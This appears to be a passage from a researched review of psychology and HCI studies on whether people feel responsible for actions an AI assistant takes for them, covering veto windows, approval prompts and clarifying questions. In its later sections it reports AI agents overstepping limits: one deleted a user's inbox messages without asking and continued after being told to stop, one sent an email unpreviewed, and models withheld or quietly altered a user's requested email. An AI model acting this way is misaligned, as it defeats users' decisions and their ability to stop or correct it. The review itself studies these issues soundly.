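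In *Action and perception in social contexts*, Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014) studied this with pairs of people. A leader pressed a key when she chose, which produced a tone, and a follower pressed another key as soon as possible after hearing it. In a second experiment, the follower's key press also produced a tone. Both people estimated the same time gaps, so the researchers could compare their perceptions of the same events.

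Leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for the gap between their own key press and the first tone. They also gave shorter estimates for the gap between that tone and the follower's key press, as if their own action had caused the follower's. When asked what the follower did, leaders often chose "reacting to the leader's signal". The differences were small, and several only just reached significance on one-tailed tests, but the pattern appeared in both experiments.

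The effect did not extend to the follower's tone. Leaders and followers gave similar estimates for it, and Pfister and colleagues found no sign of binding in either. They suggest that leaders might not have bound the tone to their own action because they knew the follower had caused it, it came long after their own key press, and other events had happened in between. But the study mainly compares leaders with followers, so similar estimates could also mean that both perceived the gap as shorter. Binding would normally be expected in followers, since they had pressed a key and produced a tone.

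These experiments reveal little about responsibility because nobody cares whether a tone sounds. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) used painful electric shocks instead. Women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and victim. The commander told the agent whether to shock the victim, and she and the agent each earned five cents for every shock. In another condition, the agent chose freely and the commander just watched.

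When the women ordered an agent to press a key, they judged the gap between the key press and the tone that followed at 477 ms. They judged it at 475 ms when they only watched, and at 437 ms when they chose and pressed the key themselves. Binding was therefore no different when they gave an order than when they watched. Yet they rated their responsibility at 82 per cent when they gave the order, not reliably below the 89 per cent they gave when they chose and pressed the key themselves. They rated it at only 41 per cent when they acted under orders.

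This could be partly because commanders spoke their orders while agents pressed a key. So in a second experiment, commanders also pressed a key, and the order appeared on the agent's screen. How responsible commanders felt depended heavily on what happened to the order.

| What happened to the order | Commander's felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| The agent saw it as given and had to obey | 90% |
| The computer showed the agent an order at random, and she had to obey that | 64% |
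| The agent saw it as given but could disobey | 42% |

Commanders' estimates of the time between their own key press and the tone did not differ across the three conditions. Caspar and colleagues suggest that the high responsibility ratings partly reflect what commanders know they should feel. That is possible, but the ratings also make sense at face value, since commanders felt most responsible when their order determined what would happen to the victim.

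Commanders felt more responsible when a computer scrambled their order than when another person, the agent, was free to ignore it, even though the agent saw their original order only in the second case. Someone else's free choice may relieve people of felt responsibility in a way that chance doesn't. But commanders also earned nothing from the shocks when the agent could disobey, and this may have lowered their responsibility ratings.

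An AI assistant that interprets its instructions falls somewhere between these cases, since it neither acts at random nor simply passes on what it is told. Whether the tenant feels relieved of responsibility may depend on whether she sees the assistant's interpretation as a decision of its own.

### Giving orders to a machine

People who give orders do not seem to feel less responsible when a machine carries them out instead of a person. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) compared people's sense of responsibility when either a human or a simple robot pressed a button on their orders. In a brain-scanning study, felt responsibility was 81 per cent with the human and 82 per cent with the robot. In a second study, with 48 people, it was 76 per cent with the human and 86 per cent with the robot. One explanation is that people can share responsibility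 with another person but not with a device. However, the robot only did what it was told, so people had little reason to think it shared the decision.

When participants only passed on an order from the experimenter, their ratings fell to 56 per cent in both studies. Their position was closer to that of a tenant who tells the assistant to end the lease because her flatmate asked her to. Binding, measured only in the second study, did not differ between any of these conditions. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics* also reports no overall difference in binding between people who acted alone, with a computer or with another person, as its authors found in a task based on joint movements.

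 In that study, people who tended to lead their partner reported more agency than those who followed.

Didion and colleagues replaced Pfister's follower with a computer. In their first experiment, participants pressed a key, heard a beep and then a synthetic voice naming a direction, and saw a square move that way. They gave a specific command by pressing the arrow key for the direction they wanted, or a general command by pressing the space bar, which let the computer pick a direction at random.

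The 35 people whose results were analysed underestimated the gap before the beep, judged the gap between the beep and the voice about right, and overestimated the gap between the voice and the movement. It made no difference whether the command was specific. But participants had no reason to care where the square went, and the computer was responding to a beep rather than directly to them.

The second experiment, with 47 people analysed, fixed both problems. The computer responded directly to the key press, and the square became a game character that won or lost ten points depending on which way it moved. Participants showed binding for the computer's spoken response, with an average error of −41.9 ms, but not for the character's movement, with an error of +30.6 ms that was not reliably different from zero. Specific commands again made no difference to binding, but they made a large difference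 to people's judgements. Whether they won or lost points, participants mostly said that they had caused the movement when they had picked the direction, and that they had not when the computer had picked it.

The binding result is good evidence that people shortened the first gap more than the second, but not that they felt no agency at all over the movement. People underestimate long gaps more than short ones, so the researchers used a regression to remove the effect of length and analysed the remaining errors. In an ordinary regression, these errors average zero across all the trials included, so if one kind of gap comes out below zero, the other will tend to come out above it. However, the researchers say that the uncorrected errors showed a similar pattern in their first experiment.

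The judgements are easier to interpret, but the experiment can't separate the effect of giving a specific command from the effect of having control. People who pressed the space bar had no control over the direction, so they were right to say that they hadn't caused the character to go that way. Those who picked a direction had full control, and they chose to win points 99 per cent of the time. Success alone can't explain the result, since people took little credit when a random move won them points. But the experiment has almost no data on specific commands that turned out badly.

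The setup also differed greatly from working with a current AI agent. Participants pressed keys, unsupervised and online, while the computer followed a script. It never had to work out what they meant, ask a question or take several steps by itself, and only points in a game were at stake. Didion and colleagues advise designers to encourage users to reflect on their actions so that they take responsibility for them, but neither experiment tested whether this works.

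### A vague and a specific instruction

Suppose the tenant tells her assistant, "Tell my landlord I'm leaving at the end of March", and it sends the email. She chose the action, knew what the assistant would do and got what she asked for. She is in much the same position as a participant who picked a direction or a commander whose order the agent had to obey. She will probably say that she ended the lease, and feel about as responsible as if she had written the email herself. She may have no particular feeling of agency when the landlord reads it, but that would be equally true if she had written it.

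If she only says "take care of the move", she looks more like the participant who pressed the space bar. But the assistant reads her calendar and tries to work out what she wants, rather than picking an action at random. If she knew that moving meant ending the lease, she could have predicted the email from her vague instruction almost as well as from a specific one, and she may feel that the email is hers. If she had been planning to sublet the flat, the email would shock her, and she would probably say that the assistant had ended her lease. She might still feel responsible for giving such a vague instruction, much as commanders still felt fairly responsible when the computer scrambled their orders.

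An instruction can also be specific about one thing and vague about another. "I'm leaving at the end of March" settles the decision and the date but not the tone. If the assistant adds an offer to repaint the kitchen, the tenant may feel that the offer wasn't hers, even though the decision to leave was.

Specific instructions can go wrong in two ways, and the experiments provide little evidence about either. The assistant might write "May" when the tenant said "March". Or it might write exactly what she said, and she then discovers that her contract required more notice. In the second case, being specific could make her feel more responsible for the mistake, because the assistant added nothing she could blame. To find out, researchers would need to compare specific instructions that lead to a bad result with vague ones that an assistant carries out as the user hoped.

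## Does being able to override keep people feeling responsible?

A tenant who tells her assistant to end her lease has made that decision herself. If the assistant instead gives her a veto window, the email ending the lease goes out unless she stops it, so it may go out without her having decided anything.

A user who could have stopped an AI from sending an email may feel responsible for it much as if she had pressed "send" herself, because leaving it alone was a choice. Or she may feel less responsible, because she is no longer the only one who can act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Its best-known form is the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. The review *Social Agency as a continuum* suggests that people may behave this way partly because they have a weaker sense of agency alongside someone who acts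 independently.

The first prediction assumes that the tenant read the announcement and thought about stopping the email. The second, stronger prediction is that if a partner's ability to act is enough to dilute responsibility, people should feel less responsible even when they act themselves and the partner does nothing. Most of the relevant experiments test that case.

### A partner who could also act

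Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018), in *Losing Control in Social Situations*, used a game in which a balloon swelled towards a pin and the player could press a button to stop it. The later the player stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost far more if it burst. The researchers chose these losses to resemble the situation of a bystander, who loses something by helping but risks a worse outcome by not helping. In half of the rounds, a second player could stop the balloon instead, in which case the first player lost nothing. Participants had met this second player before the game, but were actually playing with a computer program.

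After each round, participants rated from 1 to 8 how much control they had felt over the number of points they lost. The researchers analysed only rounds in which the participant had stopped the balloon and had seen on the screen that she had done so. Even so, the 20 people who played in a brain scanner gave ratings about half a point lower when the second player could have acted. Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017) had found in *Beyond self-serving bias* that people had a weaker sense of agency when someone else could also have acted, even though it was always obvious who had caused the outcome.

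Two results suggest that people were not just using the other player as an excuse. People tend to claim more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones, but *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* found, in an experiment with 40 people, that this bias was no larger when they decided with others than when they decided alone. In the balloon game, the presence of a second player lowered ratings by about as much after small losses as after large ones. If people had been looking for an excuse, they should have needed it most after large losses. The balloon result is only modest evidence, because stopping the balloon cost at most 30 points, worth three pence, which left people little to excuse.

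Beyer and her colleagues think that the other player makes it harder to decide when to act. Players have to guess what the other person will do, and Chambon and his colleagues argued that people feel less in control when choosing is hard. The brain scans partly fit this explanation. The precuneus, a region often active when people think about what others have in mind, was more active when a second player could act, and players rated their control lower in rounds where it was more active. But its activity did not statistically account for the second player's effect on the ratings.

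In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (2020), Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues replaced the second player with Cozmo, a small robot that stopped the balloon by tapping a cube. They had reported a pilot of this experiment in *Reduced sense of agency in human-robot interaction* (2018). In the full experiment, the thirty participants felt slightly less in control when the robot could have acted. In a second experiment, thirty other people played with an old air pump instead of the robot. The pump might break down and stop inflating the balloon, but it made no reliable difference to how in control they felt. In a third experiment, people played with both the robot and a human partner, and their ratings fell by similar amounts with each.

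Le and colleagues ran their experiments online, without a physical robot. Participants had to stop a growing circle before it turned red. In some rounds they worked with "Bobby", a smiling emoji controlled by a simple program, which could also stop the circle. The second experiment added rounds in which Bobby only watched. The table gives the average control ratings.

| Experiment | Partner or device | Ratings without it | Ratings with it |
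|---|---|---|---|
| Ciardo and colleagues, first | Robot that could act | 6.50 out of 8 | 6.23 |
| Ciardo and colleagues, second | Pump that could break down | 5.82 out of 8 | 5.72 (no reliable difference) |
| Ciardo and colleagues, third | Robot or person who could act | 6.58 out of 8 | 6.28 |
| Le and colleagues, first (123 people) | Bobby, who could act | 68.7 out of 100 | 63.5 |
| Le and colleagues, second (102 people) | Bobby, who could act | 71.6 out of 100 | 62.0 |
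| Le and colleagues, second | Bobby, who only watched | 71.6 out of 100 | 69.7 (no reliable difference) |

The drop is small but consistent, and the last row shows that Bobby's presence alone doesn't cause it, since people felt less in control only when Bobby could act. The exact numbers mean less than they seem to, because participants in the first experiment still rated their control at 32 out of 100 when the circle stopped by itself and they had no influence on it.

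Binding was slightly stronger when Bobby could act than when people worked alone. People judged the gap between stopping the circle and seeing it change colour to be 91 per cent of its real length when Bobby could act, and 98 per cent when they worked alone. In the second experiment, the figures were 84 and 89 per cent. Researchers dispute what binding measures, so this doesn't show that people felt more agency in any sense they would recognise. Le and colleagues suggest that binding increased because people had more choice, since they could have left the circle to Bobby. They also argue that the increase depends on Bobby being able to act, but the evidence for this is weaker, because binding was not reliably stronger when Bobby could act than when Bobby only watched.

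### Could the lower ratings be correct?

When a player is alone, the balloon will certainly burst unless she stops it. If a robot might stop it anyway, her button press makes less difference, so a slightly lower control rating could be accurate and need not mean that she has shifted responsibility to the robot.

Ciardo and colleagues set both the pump and the robot to step in on 60 per cent of shared rounds, once the balloon had nearly reached the pin and the player still hadn't acted. The player's action therefore made about the same difference with each. Because only the robot reliably lowered ratings, they conclude that people feel less agency when they attribute intentions to a partner.

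But Le and colleagues did not test whether the robot's effect was larger than the pump's. The drops were 0.27 points with the robot and 0.10 with the pump, in different groups of thirty, and could both come from the same small underlying effect. Players with the pump also felt less in control throughout the experiment, even when the pump was working properly. The study also did not find that people more inclined to see minds in machines reacted more strongly to Bobby. It remains a reasonable guess that people treat the machine as someone who can share the responsibility.

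### Did people hold back?

Le and colleagues' participants stopped the circle in 82 per cent of rounds when they worked alone. When Bobby could also act, they stopped it in 68 per cent of rounds in the first experiment and 66 per cent in the second. They seem to have left some of the work to him, as bystanders do.

However, the researchers had programmed Bobby to act on 30 per cent of rounds, once the circle had passed 80 per cent of its maximum size, and participants could not stop a circle he had already stopped. Suppose they were just as willing to act as before, but Bobby got there first in a share *p* of the rounds in which he was due to act. They would then stop the circle in 82.5 × (1 − 0.3*p*) per cent of rounds. That gives 68 per cent, as in the first experiment, if *p* is 57 per cent, and 66 per cent, as in the second, if *p* is 68 per cent. Participants lost fewer points if they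 waited, so Bobby could easily have been first that often. The whole drop might therefore come from his program, even if participants were no less willing to act.

How often people acted also did not predict how much control they felt. If people step in less because they feel less in control, the two should have been correlated. But the test was weak, because it compared different people's averages and each person's count depended partly on Bobby. The study also excluded anyone who acted in fewer than eight of the 24 rounds, and including them might have revealed a connection. Ciardo's third experiment also gives no sign of a connection. Participants let the robot stop the balloon in 44 per cent of shared rounds and the human partner in 37 per cent, but the two partners' effects on control ratings did not differ reliably.

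### Sharing a stop button

Bobby's role differs from that of an assistant with a veto window. The circle grows unless someone stops it, just as the assistant's email goes out unless the tenant stops it, so a participant working alone already has something like a veto window. Bobby is a second person with a veto. The closest lease case is one in which the tenant and her flatmate both receive the assistant's announcement and either can press "stop". If the tenant presses it, she may feel a little less in control than if the decision had been entirely up to her.

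When only the tenant can stop the email, she would be stopping the AI. None of the balloon and circle experiments included a partner the participant could stop. The electric-shock experiment by Caspar and colleagues is closer in one respect, because another person's decision could stand between the participant and the harm. Commanders felt much less responsible when the person receiving the order could disobey, and the drop was far larger than in any of the balloon experiments. However, the commanders had given an order and couldn't take it back.

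There is also little evidence about people who let something happen, since the main results come from rounds in which they acted. Ciardo and colleagues looked separately at rounds in which the balloon burst because nobody stopped it, and participants felt no less in control with the robot than without it. These rounds are the closest the game comes to an override that someone failed to use. But in the first experiment each person contributed only about nine to twelve of them per condition, so a drop as small as those in the main results could have gone unnoticed. Also, a player who misses the balloon because it speeds up hasn't decided to let it burst.

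### Real and nominal options

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) varied how many ways people had to intervene. Each of the 274 participants watched ten short flights by a simulated delivery drone. In every flight something went wrong, such as a broken camera, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. The screen always listed six actions, but depending on the participant's group, an AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one as unsafe. Everyone could also reject all the actions.

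In the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they were responsible for the crash on a seven-point scale.

People whom the AI left with only one of six possible actions felt less responsible than those who had two, four or all six. Felt responsibility did not differ reliably among those three groups. People with one action also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less well.

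Yet even they could reject the action, though they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues call this option a pseudo-choice, since rejecting everything could not have saved the drone. Being able to refuse does little to keep people feeling responsible if refusing cannot improve the outcome.

Nobody could have saved the drone in the tenth flight, but the people with two or more actions had no way of knowing that, and they felt responsible anyway. Feeling responsible seems to depend on believing that another choice would have helped. Faas and colleagues worry that designers will be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, and their result suggests that a convincing one might make people feel responsible. For example, an assistant that shows the tenant two differently worded drafts, both of which end her lease, might leave her feeling that she chose to end it.

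Participants' earlier flights could also explain the result. By the tenth flight, people with a single action had mostly seen the drone land safely, because the AI always left them the right action. The other groups had chosen for themselves and made more mistakes, so they had probably crashed several drones already and might readily take the blame for one more. On both accuracy and felt responsibility, the single-action group differed from the other groups, which did not reliably differ from one another. The experiment can't separate the effect of having a choice from the effect of having chosen badly before.

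It is also unclear whether participants with less choice shifted responsibility to someone or something else. They did not hold the AI's developer any more or less responsible. The researchers report no change in how responsible participants held the AI in their abstract, but their results include a difference between the groups with one and six actions. Participants with one action may also have taken "responsible" to mean only that they had caused the crash.

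In the lease case, whether the tenant can really refuse depends on her circumstances. If she can stay in her flat, discarding the assistant's draft lets her keep her home. If her notice has to arrive that evening to avoid three more months' rent, discarding the draft only makes things worse, unless she can edit it or write her own email. Without those options, the same two buttons would give her a real choice in May but only a nominal one on the last day of the notice period.

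### Letting something happen

In three experiments, Weller, Schwarz and colleagues (2020, *Something from nothing*) found that deliberately choosing not to act could give people a vivid sense of agency over the resulting events. Several legal systems punish people for failing to help, but nobody had known whether people spontaneously feel that they cause what follows from their inaction.

This supports the prediction that an available override keeps people responsible, but only for someone who decides not to use it. The tenant can decide against stopping the email only if she has thought of stopping it. If she reads the announcement at four, agrees with it and puts her phone away, her inaction is a deliberate choice of the kind Weller and her colleagues studied. If she swipes the announcement away with a dozen other notifications, she has chosen not to read it and may later feel responsible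 for her carelessness, but she never made a choice about the lease. If her phone was off all afternoon, she made neither choice. In all three cases, the assistant's log would show an announcement at four, no override and an email at six.

People tend to judge a harmful omission less harshly than an equally harmful act, which psychologists call omission bias. If the tenant judges herself as she would judge others, she may feel less responsible for deliberately letting a bad email go out than for sending it herself. This is consistent with Weller's finding, because the tenant can have a vivid sense of having let it happen and still think that sending it would have been worse.

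Using the override is a different case, because when it succeeds, nothing happens. In *To prevent means to know: Explicit but no implicit agency for prevention behavior* (Pfister, Tonn and colleagues, 2021), people judged that they had prevented an event, but binding, the indirect measure, gave no sign of a feeling of agency. So a tenant who stops the email may know that she stopped it without the kind of experience she gets from sending one. If binding does measure the feeling, this result is a problem for the comparator model, which predicts a sense of agency over the stopping.

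### Accepting a system and answering for it

People may welcome an override for reasons unrelated to responsibility. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This finding concerns whether people accept an algorithm, so it doesn't show that a little control keeps them feeling responsible. Someone can be happier to use a forecast because she may adjust it, and still blame the algorithm when the forecast turns out wrong.

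The tenant might let her assistant handle the move only because it has a stop button. If so, the button makes her more willing to delegate, and the assistant may do more for her than it would without one. Her willingness to delegate doesn't show whether she feels responsible for what the assistant does, so a researcher would have to ask her.

What a user decides beforehand may matter more than her chance to step in later. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked people to rate their sense of agency as users of household robots with four levels of autonomy. The ratings depended mainly on whether the robot acted autonomously and whether a third party was involved in programming or operating it. But users largely kept their sense of agency when they had programmed the robot themselves, even though it acted autonomously. On that evidence, a tenant who wrote the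 rule "when I sign a new lease, give notice on the old one" might feel more like the author of the resulting email than one who could have vetoed a plan the assistant made for her. This could be true even if the first tenant learned of the email only after it was sent.

None of these experiments compares a veto window with approval. A direct test would give two groups the same assistant and proposed emails, some of which later cause trouble. One group would have to approve each email, while the other would have two minutes to stop it. Participants would then say how strongly they felt they owed the recipient an explanation. If being able to override makes inaction a full choice, then among people who read a bad email, those who let it through should feel as responsible as those who approved it. If omission bias applies to people's judgments of their own conduct, those who let it through should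 feel less responsible.

The difficulty is making sure that both groups read the emails. Approval requires at least a click, but a veto window can run out without the user doing anything. If the veto group felt less responsible on average, that might only be because fewer of them knew what was being sent. Comparing only the people who read the emails wouldn't solve this, because those who read an announcement they could have ignored are probably more conscientious to begin with. The researcher would have to get everyone to read each email before the two minutes start, for example by asking a question about its contents.

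## What changes when the AI asks for confirmation first?

An email the tenant approves may feel more like her own than one that went out because she didn't stop it, since approval requires her to do something. But a tap on "yes" doesn't show how much thought she gave the email, if any.

### From proposal to action

A confirmation has five steps. The table shows what each could add to her sense of authorship, and how it can fail.

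| Step | What could make the email feel like hers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant proposes the email | She had already thought of ending the lease | The idea is new to her |
| She works out what it would do | She knows what her "yes" will bring about | The prompt is unclear or leaves out the text |
| She judges it | She compares it with what she wants and could decide otherwise | She has no real alternative, or too little time |
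| She answers | She settles the matter, perhaps after changing the draft | She taps "yes" out of habit |
| The assistant acts on her answer | What happens is what she approved | It sends something else, or ignores a "no" |

When an AI asks a tenant to confirm an email, judging the draft can probably add most to her sense of authorship, because that is when she could decide differently. Being able to edit the draft should help too. If she changes "March" to "April", she has put something of her own into the email.

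Users often can't tell from a prompt what they would be approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents that work with people's files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt gave users too little information because it showed a command rather than what the command would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line. In the lease example, if the prompt showed only "Send message to landlord?" without the message text, the tenant could approve the message without knowing that it ended her lease.

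Even a user who understands the confirmation message needs an alternative to it. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people who could only accept or reject the AI's one choice, as in an approval prompt, felt less responsible than the others. They also decided faster, so an easy choice evidently didn't make them feel more responsible. Everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show the effect of time pressure.

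A confirmation can mean little if the user gives it out of habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Some users in the file reports turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them per session. A "yes" can also cover more than the action on the screen, because some coding tools let users approve similar actions for the rest of the session. If the tenant taps "always allow" for emails to her landlord, she has confirmed one email and will learn about the rest after the AI sends them.

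Finally, the user's answer has to have an effect. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the refusals. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. Nothing in the software enforced that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking and carried on when she told it to stop.

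### An action, a plan or a question

The AI can ask the tenant to confirm an action, approve a plan or answer a clarifying question. When she confirms an action, she sees the finished email. A plan might list "end the lease, hire movers, redirect the post". She can strike out a step or change the order, which she can't do from a single email, but she hasn't read the email yet, so it could still surprise her.

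The assistant asks a clarifying question, such as "When do you want to leave?", before it drafts the email. The user's answer becomes part of the email, so she contributes to it instead of only approving it. Wegner and Wheatley's priority condition is also easier to meet, because she thinks of the date before the assistant uses it. But the assistant still decided what to ask, and she may not have thought about the matter until it asked.

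*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examined what happened when users took part in an AI agent's planning or execution. The study had 248 participants and six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying by credit card. For each task, the agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Users could repair imperfect plans and fix mistakes during execution, but in some tasks their involvement made the plan worse. Plausible but wrong plans could also mislead users into trusting the agent.

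Taking part in decisions required more mental effort and left people less confident in them. The decisions may still have felt just as much their own. A tenant who has to compare moving dates may feel less sure than one who accepts the assistant's date, partly because she knows the choice is hers.

### Questions before a picture

In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) tested clarifying questions in creative work. Their program asks questions before it generates an image, story or video. Each question comes with three to five possible answers and a "You Decide" button that leaves the choice to the AI. Users can also inspect and change the program's assumptions, for example that a cat's party takes place on a patio.

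Eight people from the researchers' own institution used the program for half an hour, then rated its effect on them from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change. "Ownership" meant feeling that the work was one's own, and "authorship" meant being willing to claim public credit for it. Felt authorship is closer to the researchers' "ownership".

| What participants rated | Whole program | Clarifying questions alone |
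|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 4.09 | 3.66 |
| Control | 3.89 | 3.66 |
| Ownership | 3.22 | 3.34 |
| Authorship | 2.75 | 3.18 |

All eight participants said the clarifying questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did. One designer reported not having thought through some of the things the questions brought up. But only half of the participants reported a strong sense of ownership. One participant, who had chosen from the program's options at every step, felt no ownership and by the end no longer knew whether the result was what they had originally wanted. Another thought they would have felt more ownership if they had started with their own idea. A third participant considered themselves the author regardless.

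The study involved eight colleagues, had no control group and relied on comparisons made from memory, so it can't show that clarifying questions increase anyone's sense of agency. But the comments show that a person can feel in control of each choice without feeling that the result is theirs. Suppose the assistant asks the tenant whether she wants to leave in March or April, and whether the email should be friendly or formal. She can answer both questions freely even though the assistant never asked whether she wants to leave.

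### Regret when the agent doesn't ask

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) looked at what happens when an agent acts without a preview. Twenty computer science students carried out five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can search files, run commands and send messages. After each task they rated it on several scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
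|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first. All 20 objected to this in their comments, and 18 said they wanted a preview, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", which people feel when an agent goes beyond what they would have authorized, even if it made no mistake. They also found it in the schedule task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

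The researchers think the email stood out because it reached another person and nobody could take it back. Checking the submission had higher stakes, but the students could verify the agent's answer before submitting. The tasks differed in other ways too, as the researchers acknowledge, and every student did them in the same order. The email also received the lowest success rating, so weaker output may explain some of the distrust. Stakes probably matter as well. In the household robot study by Yang and colleagues, 21 people tended to care more about keeping their sense of agency when a task seemed riskier.

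The agent may not have exceeded its authority by sending the email, since the task was to write and send one. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited, because there might have been something to add or leave out. This student had authorized the sending but not the wording. A tenant who says "tell my landlord I'm leaving" could object to the resulting message for the same reason, and a preview would let her change the wording before her landlord read it as hers.

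The evidence for regret is also indirect. The researchers had no regret scale and inferred regret mainly from written comments, including answers to a question that invited complaints by asking about the most confusing or risky part of each task. No student used a version of the agent that asked first, so the study can't show whether a preview would have prevented the regret.

Pochampally and colleagues measured what students preferred, not how responsible they felt. Someone can regret an email she didn't see before the agent sent it because she feels responsible for it, since she has to apologize if the agent insults the professor in her name.

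### Wanting to be asked and saying yes

People may want an assistant to ask before it acts, and they may then approve much of what it proposes. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven, such as buying travel insurance for $12 or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

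One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that an AI model referred to them. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

Participants who set rules for the assistant chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about one of the seven extra actions, they said yes 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the same actions in the group that decided on every action.

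People who choose "ask" over "never" may be more permissive, which could explain part of the gap but can't explain all of it. Of all the extra actions in the group with rules, including those that a rule blocked or allowed automatically, 60 per cent went through. Yan couldn't determine why. Perhaps people who have already set a rule feel protected and examine each request less closely, but nobody tested that.

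All three groups reported high control, with no reliable differences between them. People can therefore feel in control while allowing things they never requested. But approving an extra action isn't necessarily a mistake, because a traveller may want insurance once someone offers it. In the group that decided on everything, 88 per cent allowed a call to the airport but only 21 per cent let the assistant post publicly about the trip, so they were clearly not approving everything blindly. If the tenant's assistant offers to have the kitchen repainted and she agrees after some thought, she may well feel that the offer is hers, even though she would never have thought of it herself.

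### A final yes to the wrong decision

Even a user who reads every confirmation prompt carefully can have little control over what she is asked to approve. Yang (2026) argues in *When History Overrides Intent* that having the final say over an AI's draft is not enough to establish control over the action it carries out. The user must also be able to change her mind and have the assistant follow her new decision, even if it conflicts with what she used to want.

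Suppose the tenant has given notice and spent weeks planning her move with the assistant. She then decides to stay and asks it to write to the landlord withdrawing her notice. The assistant, still working from the old plan, drafts an email asking to move out in May instead of March. She has the final say on the draft, but she can't use it to stay in the flat, because approving the email only delays her move and rejecting it leaves her original notice in place.

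AI models sometimes behave like this. Yang had six models help a fictional founder prepare to take a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 responses, only nine carried out the decision. In 36, the email merely delayed or paused the sale of shares, and the other 45 withheld the email. These figures come from one scripted scenario, and Yang warns that newer models may behave differently.

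Yang then tested how people respond, using 360 participants and an assistant with pre-written replies. Participants helped write a letter promoting a startup they had invested in. Later in the story, another investor pulled out. Participants chose to withdraw too, signed a statement giving the reason, and asked for a cancellation letter. For one group of 60, the assistant instead presented a letter that put the investment on hold, and it didn't mention the change. Forty-five of them sent it. They rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than did people who got the letter they had requested.

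This may not be strong evidence that people approve decisions they haven't made, because many participants might not have minded the change. Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they wanted to keep the investment on hold, while 11 still wanted to cancel. Those 11 weren't necessarily misled, because the same kind of mismatch occurred when the assistant wrote the cancellation letter without changing anything. In that case, 53 of 60 people sent the letter and 26 of the 60 later said they wanted the investment on hold, so at least 19 sent a letter that conflicted with the intention they reported afterwards.

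Participants could also ask for changes, and anyone who said the letter should announce their exit received a corrected version. The experiment is therefore better evidence about noticing a change than about being unable to revise a decision. Yang's argument, however, doesn't depend on how often people notice. The tenant can decide whether a draft goes out by answering yes or no, but she also needs a way to correct it to decide what happens to her flat.

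One way an AI can make corrections easier is to ask for confirmation earlier. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people worked with an agent on multi-step tasks. Confirming at intermediate points cut completion time by about 14 per cent compared with confirming once at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. Neither result shows that participants felt more like the author of what the agent produced.

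Asking can also interrupt an action the user has already decided on. In another of Yang's groups, the assistant asked whether participants wanted to hear its view before it wrote the cancellation letter. In that group, 61 per cent sent a letter, compared with 88 per cent when the assistant wrote it straight away. Some may have reconsidered, and others may not have bothered with the extra step.

### Where evidence about feelings runs out

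All of Yang's participants signed a statement about withdrawing, but even when the assistant did as they asked, 43 per cent later favoured keeping the investment on hold, so signing evidently didn't settle the matter for them. Since everyone signed, the experiment can't show whether signing made any difference. Yang also measured people's confidence in their decision rather than their felt responsibility.

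Research on consent prompts mostly examines whether people notice and understand them. Yan cites earlier findings that people overlook or misunderstand the permissions apps request, and that repeated privacy notices become a considerable burden. These findings explain how someone can agree to something without knowing what it is, but they don't show whether that person later feels responsible for it.

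None of these studies compares how responsible people feel for the same action with and without a confirmation. Faas and colleagues came closest, but they varied the number of available actions, and every participant had to respond to the AI. The effect could plausibly go either way. A tenant who approved a disastrous email might feel more responsible because she said yes, or less because the assistant suggested it and she only agreed.

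Research on how these feelings change over time is also just beginning. Sarraf and Iden (2026), in *Agency Over Time*, plan a four-week experiment with an AI writing assistant that will vary whether the user or the system starts each interaction and how far the user can steer it. They expect people to feel a stronger sense of agency when they start the interaction themselves, and expect the ability to steer to reduce the loss of agency when the system starts it. They have published only the design, which lists sense of agency and appreciation of the AI's suggestions as outcomes, but not felt responsibility.

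## Do people feel they are the authors of messages and pictures an AI made for them?

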